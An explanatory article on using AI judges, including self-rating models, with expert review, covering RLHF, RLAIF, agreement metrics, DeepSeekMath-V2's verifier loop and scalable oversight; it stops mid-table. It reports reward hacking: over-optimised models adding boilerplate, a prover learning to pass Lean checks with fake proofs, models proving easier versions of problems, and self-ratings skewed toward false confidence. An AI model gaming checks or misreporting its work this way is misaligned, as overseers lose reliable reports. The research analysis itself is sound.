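# AI models that rate their own outputs while experts review the ratings: how the method works and where it fails

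## What the method is and where it came from

Developers of AI models sometimes have a model rate outputs, including its own, while human experts check a share of the ratings, because the experts don't have time to rate every output themselves. Experts first rate a sample of outputs, and developers train a second model, the judge, to reproduce those ratings. The judge then rates far more outputs than the experts could read. The experts review some of the judge's ratings, and developers use their corrections to train it further. Developers often build the judge from the same underlying model as the generator, which is the model that produces the outputs, so the judge's ratings are in effect self-ratings.

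A hospital group might have five doctors available to review 100,000 answers that a language model has written to patients' questions. At five minutes an answer, reading them all would take the doctors about ten months of full-time work. Instead, they could write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer, such as whether it mentions the dangerous possibility and whether the dose is right. They would rate 1,000 answers against it and add a short reason, or rationale, for each rating, which would take each doctor about two working days. Engineers would then train a model, called the judge, on the 1,000 rated answers and use it to rate the other 99,000.

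The doctors then review a few hundred of the judge's ratings, some chosen at random and some because there is reason to doubt them, and correct the ones they disagree with. Sending a doubtful rating to an expert is called escalation. The engineers add the corrections to the training examples and retrain the judge, and the new judge rates again. If the engineers also use the ratings to train the generator, its answers will gradually stop resembling the 1,000 that the doctors started from, which is one reason to repeat the review and retraining.

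Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first half of this method in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. They gathered 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They used a small part of these scores, covering 2 to 46 medical cases per task, to train an open model, Qwen3-32B, as a judge. On one set of difficult diagnostic cases, training on 93 scored answers from two cases raised the judge's agreement with the physicians from 46% to 61%. The physicians agreed with one another 67% of the time.

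Buckley and colleagues then showed GPT-5 a little more of each case at a time and had the judge score thousands of the resulting answers, more than any panel of doctors would take on. On published hospital cases, GPT-5 had the right diagnosis in its top ten 42% of the time after seeing about 40 words or fewer. No physician systematically reviewed these new scores, though. The researchers print one borderline example and suggest that the judge may have picked up the leniency of the physicians it learned from, a problem that expert review is meant to catch.

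*NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on the care of nasopharyngeal cancer, gives an example of the review stage. Its physicians audited an automated judge on 811 labels, each about one rubric criterion, from 48 model responses. The sample leaned towards cases with high disagreement between judges, large score gaps or safety-sensitive content, where an error was likely or would be serious. It also included control cases that the researchers expected to be easy.

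The best description of the whole loop in daily use comes from Meta. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how the company measures the quality of AI agents that answer customers on behalf of merchants. An AI judge and a human reviewer both label each sampled conversation, and the reviewer does not see the judge's label. If they agree, the label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit some of those decisions, and a smaller expert tier can overrule them. A disagreement may lead to a corrected human label, a clearer guideline or a better judge, so it doesn't automatically count against the judge.

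### From human preferences to AI feedback

The parts of the loop come from reinforcement learning. A model acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but there is no such score for how good a summary is or how kind a reply is.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, avoided this problem by learning the reward from people. Contractors with no special expertise watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the reward model's scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of human feedback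 was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which would be hard to specify in code.

The link between scores and choices is a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ the scores $r(y_1)$ and $r(y_2)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A reward model is a simple kind of judge that outputs a number without a rationale.

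Applied to language models, the procedure became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples. People then compare pairs of its outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the generator trains against the reward model. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

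Here $\pi$ is the generator in training, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the generator's output. The second term measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the generator can learn to produce text that the reward model scores highly but people find bad.

RLHF still needs tens of thousands of human comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of these with comparisons by an AI model and called the result reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The only human guidance on harmlessness was 16 written principles and a few worked examples. A model first used the principles to criticise and revise its own harmful answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions.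 Next, a model read pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons about harm, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train one reward model.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues also saw an early case of over-optimisation, where training on a judge's ratings continues after people stop seeing improvement. Some over-trained versions added the same reassuring boilerplate to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

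In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested AI feedback against human feedback with everything else held equal, which the work described above had not done. They trained small generators from Google's PaLM 2 family on either human preferences or the preferences of a larger PaLM 2 model, and asked people to compare the results with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning.

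| What people judged | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the RLAIF summaries to the RLHF ones exactly half the time. Some of the gain over the baseline came from longer summaries. After correcting for length, the win rates against the baseline fell to 61% and 59%, but the two methods stayed level. Each AI label cost an estimated 6 cents, compared with 67 cents for a human label.

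The AI labeller matched human choices on summaries 78% of the time, and humans matched each other 73–77% of the time, but these figures are not directly comparable because Lee and colleagues computed the 78% only on pairs where the human annotator had been very sure. The reward model trained on human labels predicted fresh human choices better than the one trained on AI labels (79.3% against 74.2% on summaries), yet the final summaries were equally good. A judge's accuracy on a test set is evidently an imperfect guide to the results of training a model on its judgements.

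The result is also weak evidence about expert work, because the summaries were of Reddit posts and ordinary annotators could tell a good one from a bad one. Lee and colleagues wrote that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

The next step was to train the AI labeller on human choices instead of using it without further training. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Generative Reward Models*, using a small Llama model that writes out its reasoning before it picks the better answer. Before this training, the model chose correctly 67.75% of the time on a large general dataset. The best trained version reached 73.9%, about the same as a conventional reward model. The "correct" choices in that dataset came from another AI model, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn a given rater's preferences, but not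 whether it can learn an expert's.

### What sets the loop apart

In plain RLHF, people supply all the labels, and nobody corrects the reward model's individual scores. The 2017 experiments came close to a review loop because people kept comparing new clips as the agent changed. Christiano and colleagues found that this stopped the agent from exploiting flaws in the reward model. But those people judged the clips from scratch instead of reviewing existing ratings.

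RLAIF with an off-the-shelf judge uses many AI ratings but no expert ratings. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, a 2025 overview, describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. Collecting more ratings averages out noise but not bias. Buckley and colleagues showed this bias by having three leading models score the same diagnostic answers with the same rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average of 74%, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. The order changed on other tasks, so a fixed correction to one model's scores would not have helped.

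Pure self-rewarding goes further still: a model rates its own outputs and trains on the ratings, with no expert checking them.

Experts take part in the loop at two points. They first rate outputs to set the standard the judge should apply. Later, they review the judge's ratings to check whether it still applies that standard to outputs nobody had seen when training began. Many real systems include only one of these steps.

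### Measuring quality and training the generator

A judge's ratings can be used to measure the generator or to train it, and a judge that suits one purpose may not suit the other. Buckley and colleagues use their judge to measure, as do Luo and Gao. The generator does not learn from the ratings, so the judge's mistakes stay roughly the same, and experts can estimate their size from a sample and allow for them. In training, the ratings become the reward, and the generator learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates.

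Training also requires judges to make finer distinctions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges without human labels by checking whether their preferences were consistent, for example whether they stayed the same when two answers swapped places. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from one model, as they do during training. Inconsistency was about 200% higher in the hard version. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges tested, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. A good record at ranking different models is therefore weak evidence that a judge will provide a good reward signal for training.

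### How to tell whether a judge agrees with the experts

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It can make a judge look much better than it is when most outputs are good.

Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 90% of 1,000 outputs and agree on 90% of them. If the judge handed out its passes at random, both would pass an output 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judge has covered:

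$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 90% agreement has turned into something rather mediocre.

In the example, the judge and the expert both pass 850 outputs and both fail 50. They disagree on the other 100. Each passes 900 in total, so the judge passes 50 that the expert fails and fails 50 that the expert passes. Pass-recall, the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes, is 850 out of 900, or 94%. Fail-recall, the share of truly bad outputs that the judge rejects, is 50 out of 100, so half the bad outputs get through. Fail-recall is the more important measure for anyone worried about dangerous medical advice.

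Real judges show the same pattern. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared several judges with physicians on 6,853 labelled rubric criteria. Each verdict is on whether an answer meets one criterion, so "met" replaces "pass". The agreement column covers only criteria on which the physicians agreed with each other.

| Judge | Agreement | Pass-recall | Fail-recall |
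|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

A judge that approves everything scores 13 points higher than GPT-5 on agreement, even though it misses every failure. The project chose gpt-oss-120b, whose errors were more evenly spread and whose overall rate of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians'.

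Kappa and agreement can move in opposite directions. When Buckley and colleagues trained their judge on emergency-room cases, agreement rose from 87% to 91% while kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. The two measure somewhat different things, since their agreement figure counts any score within one point of the physicians' as a match, while their version of kappa penalises large misses more than small ones.

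Luo and Gao prefer a single figure, pass-recall plus fail-recall minus 1, which they call the net detection rate. In the worked example it is also 0.44, because judge and expert pass the same share of outputs. If a judge's error rates stay constant, the change in its ratings equals the real change in quality multiplied by this figure, so at 0.5 a ten-point improvement would appear as about five points. Meta's judge had been in production for more than a year when the team first measured it this way on failures caused by the agent itself. It scored −0.022, which is no better than guessing, although the usual checks on its separate components had looked acceptable. In later audits it reached 0.22, 0.33 and finally 0.550. The team was also revising guidelines and retraining human reviewers over this period, so the gain can't be attributed to changes in the judge alone.

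When ratings are scores or rankings, researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship, and Spearman's measures how closely their rank orders match. *Beyond the Individual* (2026), on AI systems that write clinical intake notes, found Pearson correlations of 0.664 to 0.862 between a judge and licensed physicians on one of its datasets. Correlation does not detect leniency, so a judge that scores every answer two points higher than the expert does still correlates perfectly with the expert.

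Kendall's tau, another rank measure, is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), off-the-shelf judges mostly agreed with specialists about which AI model was best but disagreed with them about the rest of the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged a tau of 0.467. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.200, meaning it reversed the specialists' order for more pairs than it matched.

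All of these measures treat the expert's verdict as the truth, but experts disagree. In two well-known datasets that Feng and colleagues cite, human raters agreed only 63% and 66% of the time. A judge's score means little unless we know how often two experts agree on the same task, and a small panel gives an unreliable estimate of that. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of three human validators in the 36 studies that used any. HealthBench, the source of the rubrics in the Zanzibar study, drew on 262 physicians. High agreement between people doesn't prove them right, either. Luo and Gao point out that reviewers who label almost everything negative will agree very often, and that their agreement can fall as they start to find positives they had missed.

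## A complete loop step by step: a model that marks its own proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes mathematical proofs and marks them itself. DeepSeek describes nearly the whole loop in one paper. Mathematicians rate proofs, and a judge learns from their ratings. The mathematicians then review the judge's reasons, and by the end the judge labels the training data for its own successor. DeepSeek calls the judge a "verifier". It also uses a meta-judge, a model that rates the judge's ratings, and calls this step "meta-verification".

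Developers usually train models on mathematics by rewarding a final answer that matches the known one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this is not enough. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer to compare. A person or a model therefore has to read the argument itself.

### Teaching a judge to score proofs

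The team collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiad problems and others that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of mistakes, so the team had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample on a rubric that gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one that is sound overall but has minor errors or skips some details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

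The judge sees the problem and the proof but no model solution. It writes an analysis of the faults it has found, which is its rationale, and then gives a score. If $s$ is the mathematician's score and $s'$ is the judge's, the reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

An exact match earns 1, a score one level off earns 0.5, and a perfect mark for a worthless proof earns 0. The team multiplies this by a format reward, which is 1 if the response contains an analysis and a score in the required form and 0 otherwise.

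### The right score for the wrong reasons

Suppose step 4 of a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the mathematician scores the proof 0. The judge misses this error, marks a correct inequality in step 2 as wrong, and also scores the proof 0. It receives the full reward because the formula compares only the scores. A generator that used the judge's analysis to revise its proof would rewrite step 2 and leave the error in step 4.

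The same problem occurs outside proofs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied software access rules, where a program can compute the true reasons for each decision. It found that a reward based only on the verdict was no better than chance at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

Much newer models also often give bad reasons for correct verdicts. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with PhD-level training mark 888 AI-written proofs and list the faults in each. Eleven models then judged the same proofs. Average fail-recall, the share of faulty proofs that a model rejects, dropped by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if the model identified the right faults. For GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, fail-recall dropped from 73.3% to 55.1%.

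DeepSeek's remedy was a second round of expert work. Mathematicians scored the judge's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the cited faults existed and whether they justified the score. The team trained a meta-judge to reproduce these scores, with the same kind of reward as before. An analysis gets 0 from the meta-judge if every fault it cites is wrong, and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the faults are real but the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit them. The judge's reward then became

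$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The team multiplies the terms, so the judge in the example now gets a reward of 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. If the team had added them, the judge would still have been rewarded for its lucky score.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-judge produced both averages, and the judge had just been trained to raise them, so some of the gain could be over-optimisation. New scores from the mathematicians would have shown whether it was, but the paper reports none.

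Kong and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they compared judges with expert labels. They trained two judges from the same starting model, one on verdicts alone and the other on verdicts and reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the judge trained on reasons had higher fail-recall (72.1% against 67.3%) and about the same pass-recall (66.1% against 65.5%). With so few proofs, the difference in fail-recall may be due to just two or three of them.

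If the gain is real, it may come from a difference between the two meta-judges. *AdvancedMathBench* gives its meta-judge the experts' list of faults, so it can mark an analysis down for missing one. DeepSeek's meta-judge has no such list and is instructed not to penalize missed faults. It has to accept an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof.

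That rule does little harm as long as the mathematicians' scores are part of the reward. A judge that passes a worthless proof gets an $R_{\text{score}}$ of 0, however the meta-judge rates its analysis. The expert scores therefore penalize missed faults, while the meta-judge penalizes invented ones. Removing the expert scores removes the penalty for missed faults.

### Rewarding the generator for admitting mistakes

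Once the team had a judge, they could train a generator to write proofs that the judge scored highly. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to rate the proof as correct, even when the separate judge easily found flaws. It could still repair a proof after outside criticism.

The team therefore made the self-rating part of the reward. Each response contains a proof followed by the generator's own analysis and score, on the same rubric that the judge uses. If the judge gives the proof $s$, the generator gives it $s'$, and the meta-judge gives the generator's analysis $m$, a correctly formatted response earns

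$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw and the judge scores it 0. If the generator also marks it 0 and describes the flaw accurately, the generator earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If the generator marks the proof perfect, the score term falls to 0 and it earns nothing. The table shows other cases, assuming that the meta-judge fully accepts each analysis.

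| The proof | Judge's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal flaw, honestly marked | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw, marked perfect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minor gap, honestly marked | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gap, marked perfect | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Correct, marked perfect | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal flaw the judge missed, honestly marked | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatal flaw the judge missed, marked perfect | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

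A correct proof earns far more reward than an honest rating of a bad one, so the generator can't score well by writing bad proofs and admitting they are bad. But the formula rewards self-ratings for agreeing with the judge, so it rewards honesty only when the judge is right. The last two rows show that when the judge misses a fatal flaw, an honest self-rating lowers the generator's reward by 0.24.

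It also slightly favours confidence. Suppose the judge will give a proof either 1 or 0, with a 50% chance of each. If the model claims the proof is perfect, it earns the self-rating bonus half the time, and the meta-judge will accept the claim because it cites no faults. If the model admits the proof fails, it is also right half the time, but the meta-judge may object to some of the faults it lists. If such admissions score 0.8 on average with the meta-judge, claiming perfection has the higher expected bonus whenever the proof has more than about a 44% chance of passing.

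In use, the generator writes a proof, marks it and revises it until it gives the proof a perfect score or runs out of rounds. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), proofs improved as the team allowed more rounds, up to eight. When the generator picked the best of 32 attempts by its own scores, the chosen proofs were rated much higher than the average attempt. DeepSeek's own judge measured both improvements, and it may favour work from DeepSeek's model.

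In each round, the team trains the judge first and then starts the generator from the judge's weights. From the second round on, the new judge starts from a model that can both write and mark proofs. The final model also does both, so it is literally rating its own work.

### Taking the mathematicians out of the labelling

As the generator improves, its remaining mistakes become subtler, and the judge needs newly labelled proofs to keep up. At first, the team gave the mathematicians several of the judge's analyses with each proof, so that they could check suspected faults instead of hunting for them unaided. It then automated the process with the following rule:

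1. The judge writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-judge checks each analysis that reports a fault *m* times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks uphold it.
3. The pipeline takes the lowest score that any analysis gave. If at least *k* valid analyses gave that score, it becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported fault survives the checks, the proof gets a label of 1.
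5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to the mathematicians.

The paper gives no values for *n*, *m* and *k*. Suppose *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, and six analyses find nothing wrong with a proof while two give it 0. If each of those two is upheld by at least three of its five checks, the label is 0. If neither is, the label is 1. If only one is, the proof goes to the mathematicians or is discarded.

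Some invented figures show why the rule needs both repeated analyses and a meta-judge. Say that one analysis has a 20% chance of catching the flaw in a bad proof and a 5% chance of inventing a flaw in a good one. Eight analyses then have an 83% chance of catching the real flaw at least once:

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^8 \approx 0.83$$

By the same calculation, however, at least one of the eight analyses will report an invented fault in 34% of good proofs. If a meta-judge then upholds 90% of real faults and 10% of invented ones, and one upheld fault is enough to fail a proof, 80% of bad proofs fail and only 4% of good ones do. A simple majority vote among the eight analyses would catch the flaw only about 1% of the time, because at least five of them would have to find it.

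*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on olympiad proofs graded by people. Adding more checks barely changed the results under majority voting, but kept improving them when a proof was rejected as soon as any check found a fault. In the most efficient version, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first fault. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the balanced score, which combines pass-recall and fail-recall, from 0.78 to 0.85, although pass-recall fell from 92% to 86%.

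Raising *k* makes DeepSeek's rule more cautious about failing a proof, but it doesn't help catch flaws that go unnoticed. In the invented example with *k* = 2, the pipeline fails 44% of bad proofs and sets aside 36%. The other 20% still get a perfect label because no analysis reported a fault that survived the checks.

More analyses would shrink that 20%, but only if each has an independent chance of finding the flaw. They all come from the same model, so if the judge never recognises a certain kind of mistake, 64 analyses will miss it just as eight would. The pipeline will then label proofs with that mistake as perfect and reward the next judge for passing them, which can teach it to miss the mistake too.

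In the last two training rounds, this pipeline replaced human labelling entirely. Those rounds presumably left out disputed proofs, which would have removed some of the hardest cases from the training data. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks "confirmed that the automated labels aligned well with expert judgments", but they don't report how many proofs the experts checked, how often the experts agreed with the labels or how many bad proofs had received a perfect label. The last number would be the most useful, since good overall agreement can hide missed faults, as it did in the Zanzibar study.

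### Is it easier to review a judgement than to make one?

Shao and colleagues justify the automation by claiming that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one from scratch. Much of the case for expert review rests on the same claim, since it suggests that a few experts could oversee a judge whose work they would struggle to do themselves.

It is convincing for faults that the judge reports. If the judge says that step 4 divides by zero, the reviewer can check that one line. Huang and colleagues looked at 20 olympiad proofs that human graders had accepted and GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine of them and a minor error in another nine, and its other two complaints were baseless. The graders had missed these errors when they read the whole proof, but the researchers could confirm them once the model had pointed them out. This only saves much time if the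 judge is good, though. When the researchers did the same with a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 complaints were baseless.

*AdvancedMathBench* shows an even sharper contrast between judging proofs and reviewing those judgments. Its meta-judge, gpt-oss-120b, is an open model that judges proofs poorly, rejecting only 38.7% of the bad ones. When the same model has the experts' list of faults and only needs to compare a judge's analysis with it, it agrees with human assessors 96.7% of the time. Reviewing is much easier in this case only because experts have already found the faults.

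Faults that the judge misses are harder to review than those it reports, because they leave the reviewer nothing to check. To find out whether "no errors" is true, the reviewer has to read the proof, which is the task the judge was supposed to take over. DeepSeek's meta-judge automatically accepts analyses that report no errors, so meta-verification is easier partly because it leaves out the hard work of looking for missed faults.

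Missed faults are also the bigger problem in judging proofs. Huang and colleagues found that strong and weak models accept good proofs at almost the same rate and differ mainly in how many bad ones they catch. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 bad proofs and a weaker open model accepted 251. Well over 80% of the bad proofs each model accepted contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument, which a reader may notice only by following the whole proof.

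A proof can fail to answer the question even when every step is valid. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for attempting open problems, reports that models sometimes changed the problem slightly, such as by adding an assumption or taking only a special case, and then proved the new version. A judge with too many things to check at once tended to miss critical issues.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) test the claim most directly in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators, to answer multiple-choice questions. Some answered directly. Others saw two such answers with their reasoning, criticised them and gave their own answer. A third group reviewed two of these critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for reviews of critiques.

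Part of that rise came from the extra work behind each later answer. A reviewer of critiques draws on two answers and two critiques, so Wen and colleagues also compared the stages at equal effort by letting several people at the earlier stages vote. The three figures were then 82%, 87% and 91%. On civil-service exam questions, a 16-point improvement shrank to about two points. Reviewing still helped, but much less than in the raw figures. In mathematics it was also no quicker, since every stage took around 15 minutes a question.

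People gained less from reviewing a model's critiques. On harder mathematics questions, they were right 44% of the time on their own and 69% after seeing answers from Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 63%. Reviewing the model's critiques of its own answers raised their accuracy to 70%. On an English test, reviewing the critiques lowered their accuracy from 67% to 64%.

The missed-fault problem was plainest when models did the reviewing. Wen and colleagues gave two small models pairs of answers to questions the models often got wrong. When both answers were wrong, Gemma 2 9B found the right answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 1.1%. When they reviewed two wrong critiques, the rates were 4.8% and 1.6%. These models are old and weak by current standards, but a reviewer of any ability will struggle if everything it reads contains the same mistake.

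A meta-judge could also look for missed faults. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried this with a model that checked each step of a solution, criticised its own check for both missed mistakes and false alarms, and then merged the two. This worked better than a single check. Checking the solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on each step worked better still, but used far more computing. The majority votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 hand-labelled steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

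This success with voting is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result because the votes were on different things. Rahman and colleagues took a separate vote on every step, whereas in a vote on a whole proof, the other checks can outvote the one that found the error. Both results favour checking the work again over reviewing the findings of an earlier check. Experts therefore have to spend some of their time on outputs in which the judge found nothing wrong.

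### Contest scores and machine-checked proofs

The best evidence that DeepSeek's loop worked comes from contests, because mathematicians marked the final proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. Both results reached gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

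To reach those scores, the system began each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in total. It then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. For the problems it fully solved, the final proofs did pass all 64, and when it failed, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof. These results are good evidence that the judge is accurate, but they cover only 24 problems and the proofs that the judge itself rated highest.

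These scores are now out of date. *QED-Nano* (2026) reports that by April 2026, a tiny model with a similar system of repeated checking and revision could match or beat DeepSeekMath-V2. A human evaluator mostly agreed with that project's AI grader, which occasionally gave scores that were a little too high.

Mathematics has also gained a grader that needs no expert ratings. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, as correct. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

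The formal statement needs its own check because Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written. It doesn't check whether that statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A model that proves an easier version without noting the change, as in the *QED* experiments, could produce a valid proof that Lean accepts.

During training, a model can also learn to exploit gaps in the software around Lean. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) let its model add its own commands and helper definitions to its proofs, and the model learned to use them to produce fake proofs that passed the checks. The team wrote a stricter checker and resumed training from an earlier point, which largely stopped the cheating.

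Formal checks can also help a judge assess proofs written in ordinary language. *FaithSieve* (2026) breaks a written proof into small claims, tests some of them formally and passes the results to the judge. On 350 olympiad problems, this raised the share of proofs that GPT-5.4 judged correctly, including identifying the first wrong step if there was one, from 72% to 81%. Doctors and lawyers have no equivalent of Lean for most of their work, so a model that judges work in those fields still has to learn its standards from experts.

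## What a judge can learn from expert ratings

Experts can show a judge their standards by scoring an output, picking the better of two outputs, marking an output as pass or fail, or explaining what is wrong with it.

Scores are the most common choice. Of the 49 medical studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, 42 had the judge score outputs one at a time. But one doctor may give a 3 to an answer that another would give a 4. Choosing the better of two answers avoids this problem, and according to the review, both people and AI judges are more consistent on subjective questions when they compare than when they score. But comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 comparisons, and the better answer in a pair may still be dangerous.

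Developers can use a pass/fail label to decide what to do with an output, but the label doesn't distinguish an answer that narrowly fails from one that fails badly. It also doesn't include the reason for the rating. If a doctor fails an answer about chest pain, the cause might be a wrong dose, a cold tone or the lack of any advice to call an ambulance, and a judge given only the label could learn to penalize any of these. A one-line rationale gives the reason, but it takes the doctor longer to write.

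### Three ways to build the judge

Engineers can use expert ratings to rewrite the judge's rubric, to supply examples for its prompt, or to change its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Many teams combine these methods.

A rewritten rubric is still plain text, so experts can read it and object to it. It can also be used with another model. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), researchers hand-rated 540 texts for faithfulness to the data behind them and used the ratings to improve a judge's prompt. They tuned the prompt with a DeepSeek model and held back 108 further texts as a check. After trying the finished prompt on three other models as well, they chose Kimi K3 as their main judge. However, a rubric can only include what a person or model manages to put into words.

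Putting rated examples in the judge's prompt requires the fewest expert ratings. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a tool built a judge's prompt from 20 human-rated samples, and the judge's average alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The 0.86 comes from only ten other samples, so a few ratings could account for the gain. The judge also has to reread the examples for each output it rates, which adds to the cost of each rating.

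Changing a judge's weights can teach it patterns that nobody has written down, sometimes with little data. Buckley and colleagues improved their diagnostic judge using the physicians' scores for 93 answers. According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), small judges trained this way can outperform much larger models that work from a prompt alone. But most of the judges in that study had trouble with answers from models newer than those they had trained on, and all of them lost some accuracy on questions they hadn't seen in training.

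Experts have to test a retrained judge to find out what it has learned, because nobody can read that from its new weights. The scoping review recommends checking the judge on fresh clinical data and testing it again for bias after every round of training. This work continues for as long as corrections are used to retrain the judge.

### Unbalanced examples make a judge lenient

The choice of prompt examples can distort a judge's verdicts even when every example is labeled correctly. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small Llama model judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers, and changed only the four examples in its prompt. Two graduate-level annotators rated 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another AI model settled their disagreements.

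| Examples in the prompt | Passed, NExT-QA | Passed, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 3 fails | 58.0% | 64.0% |
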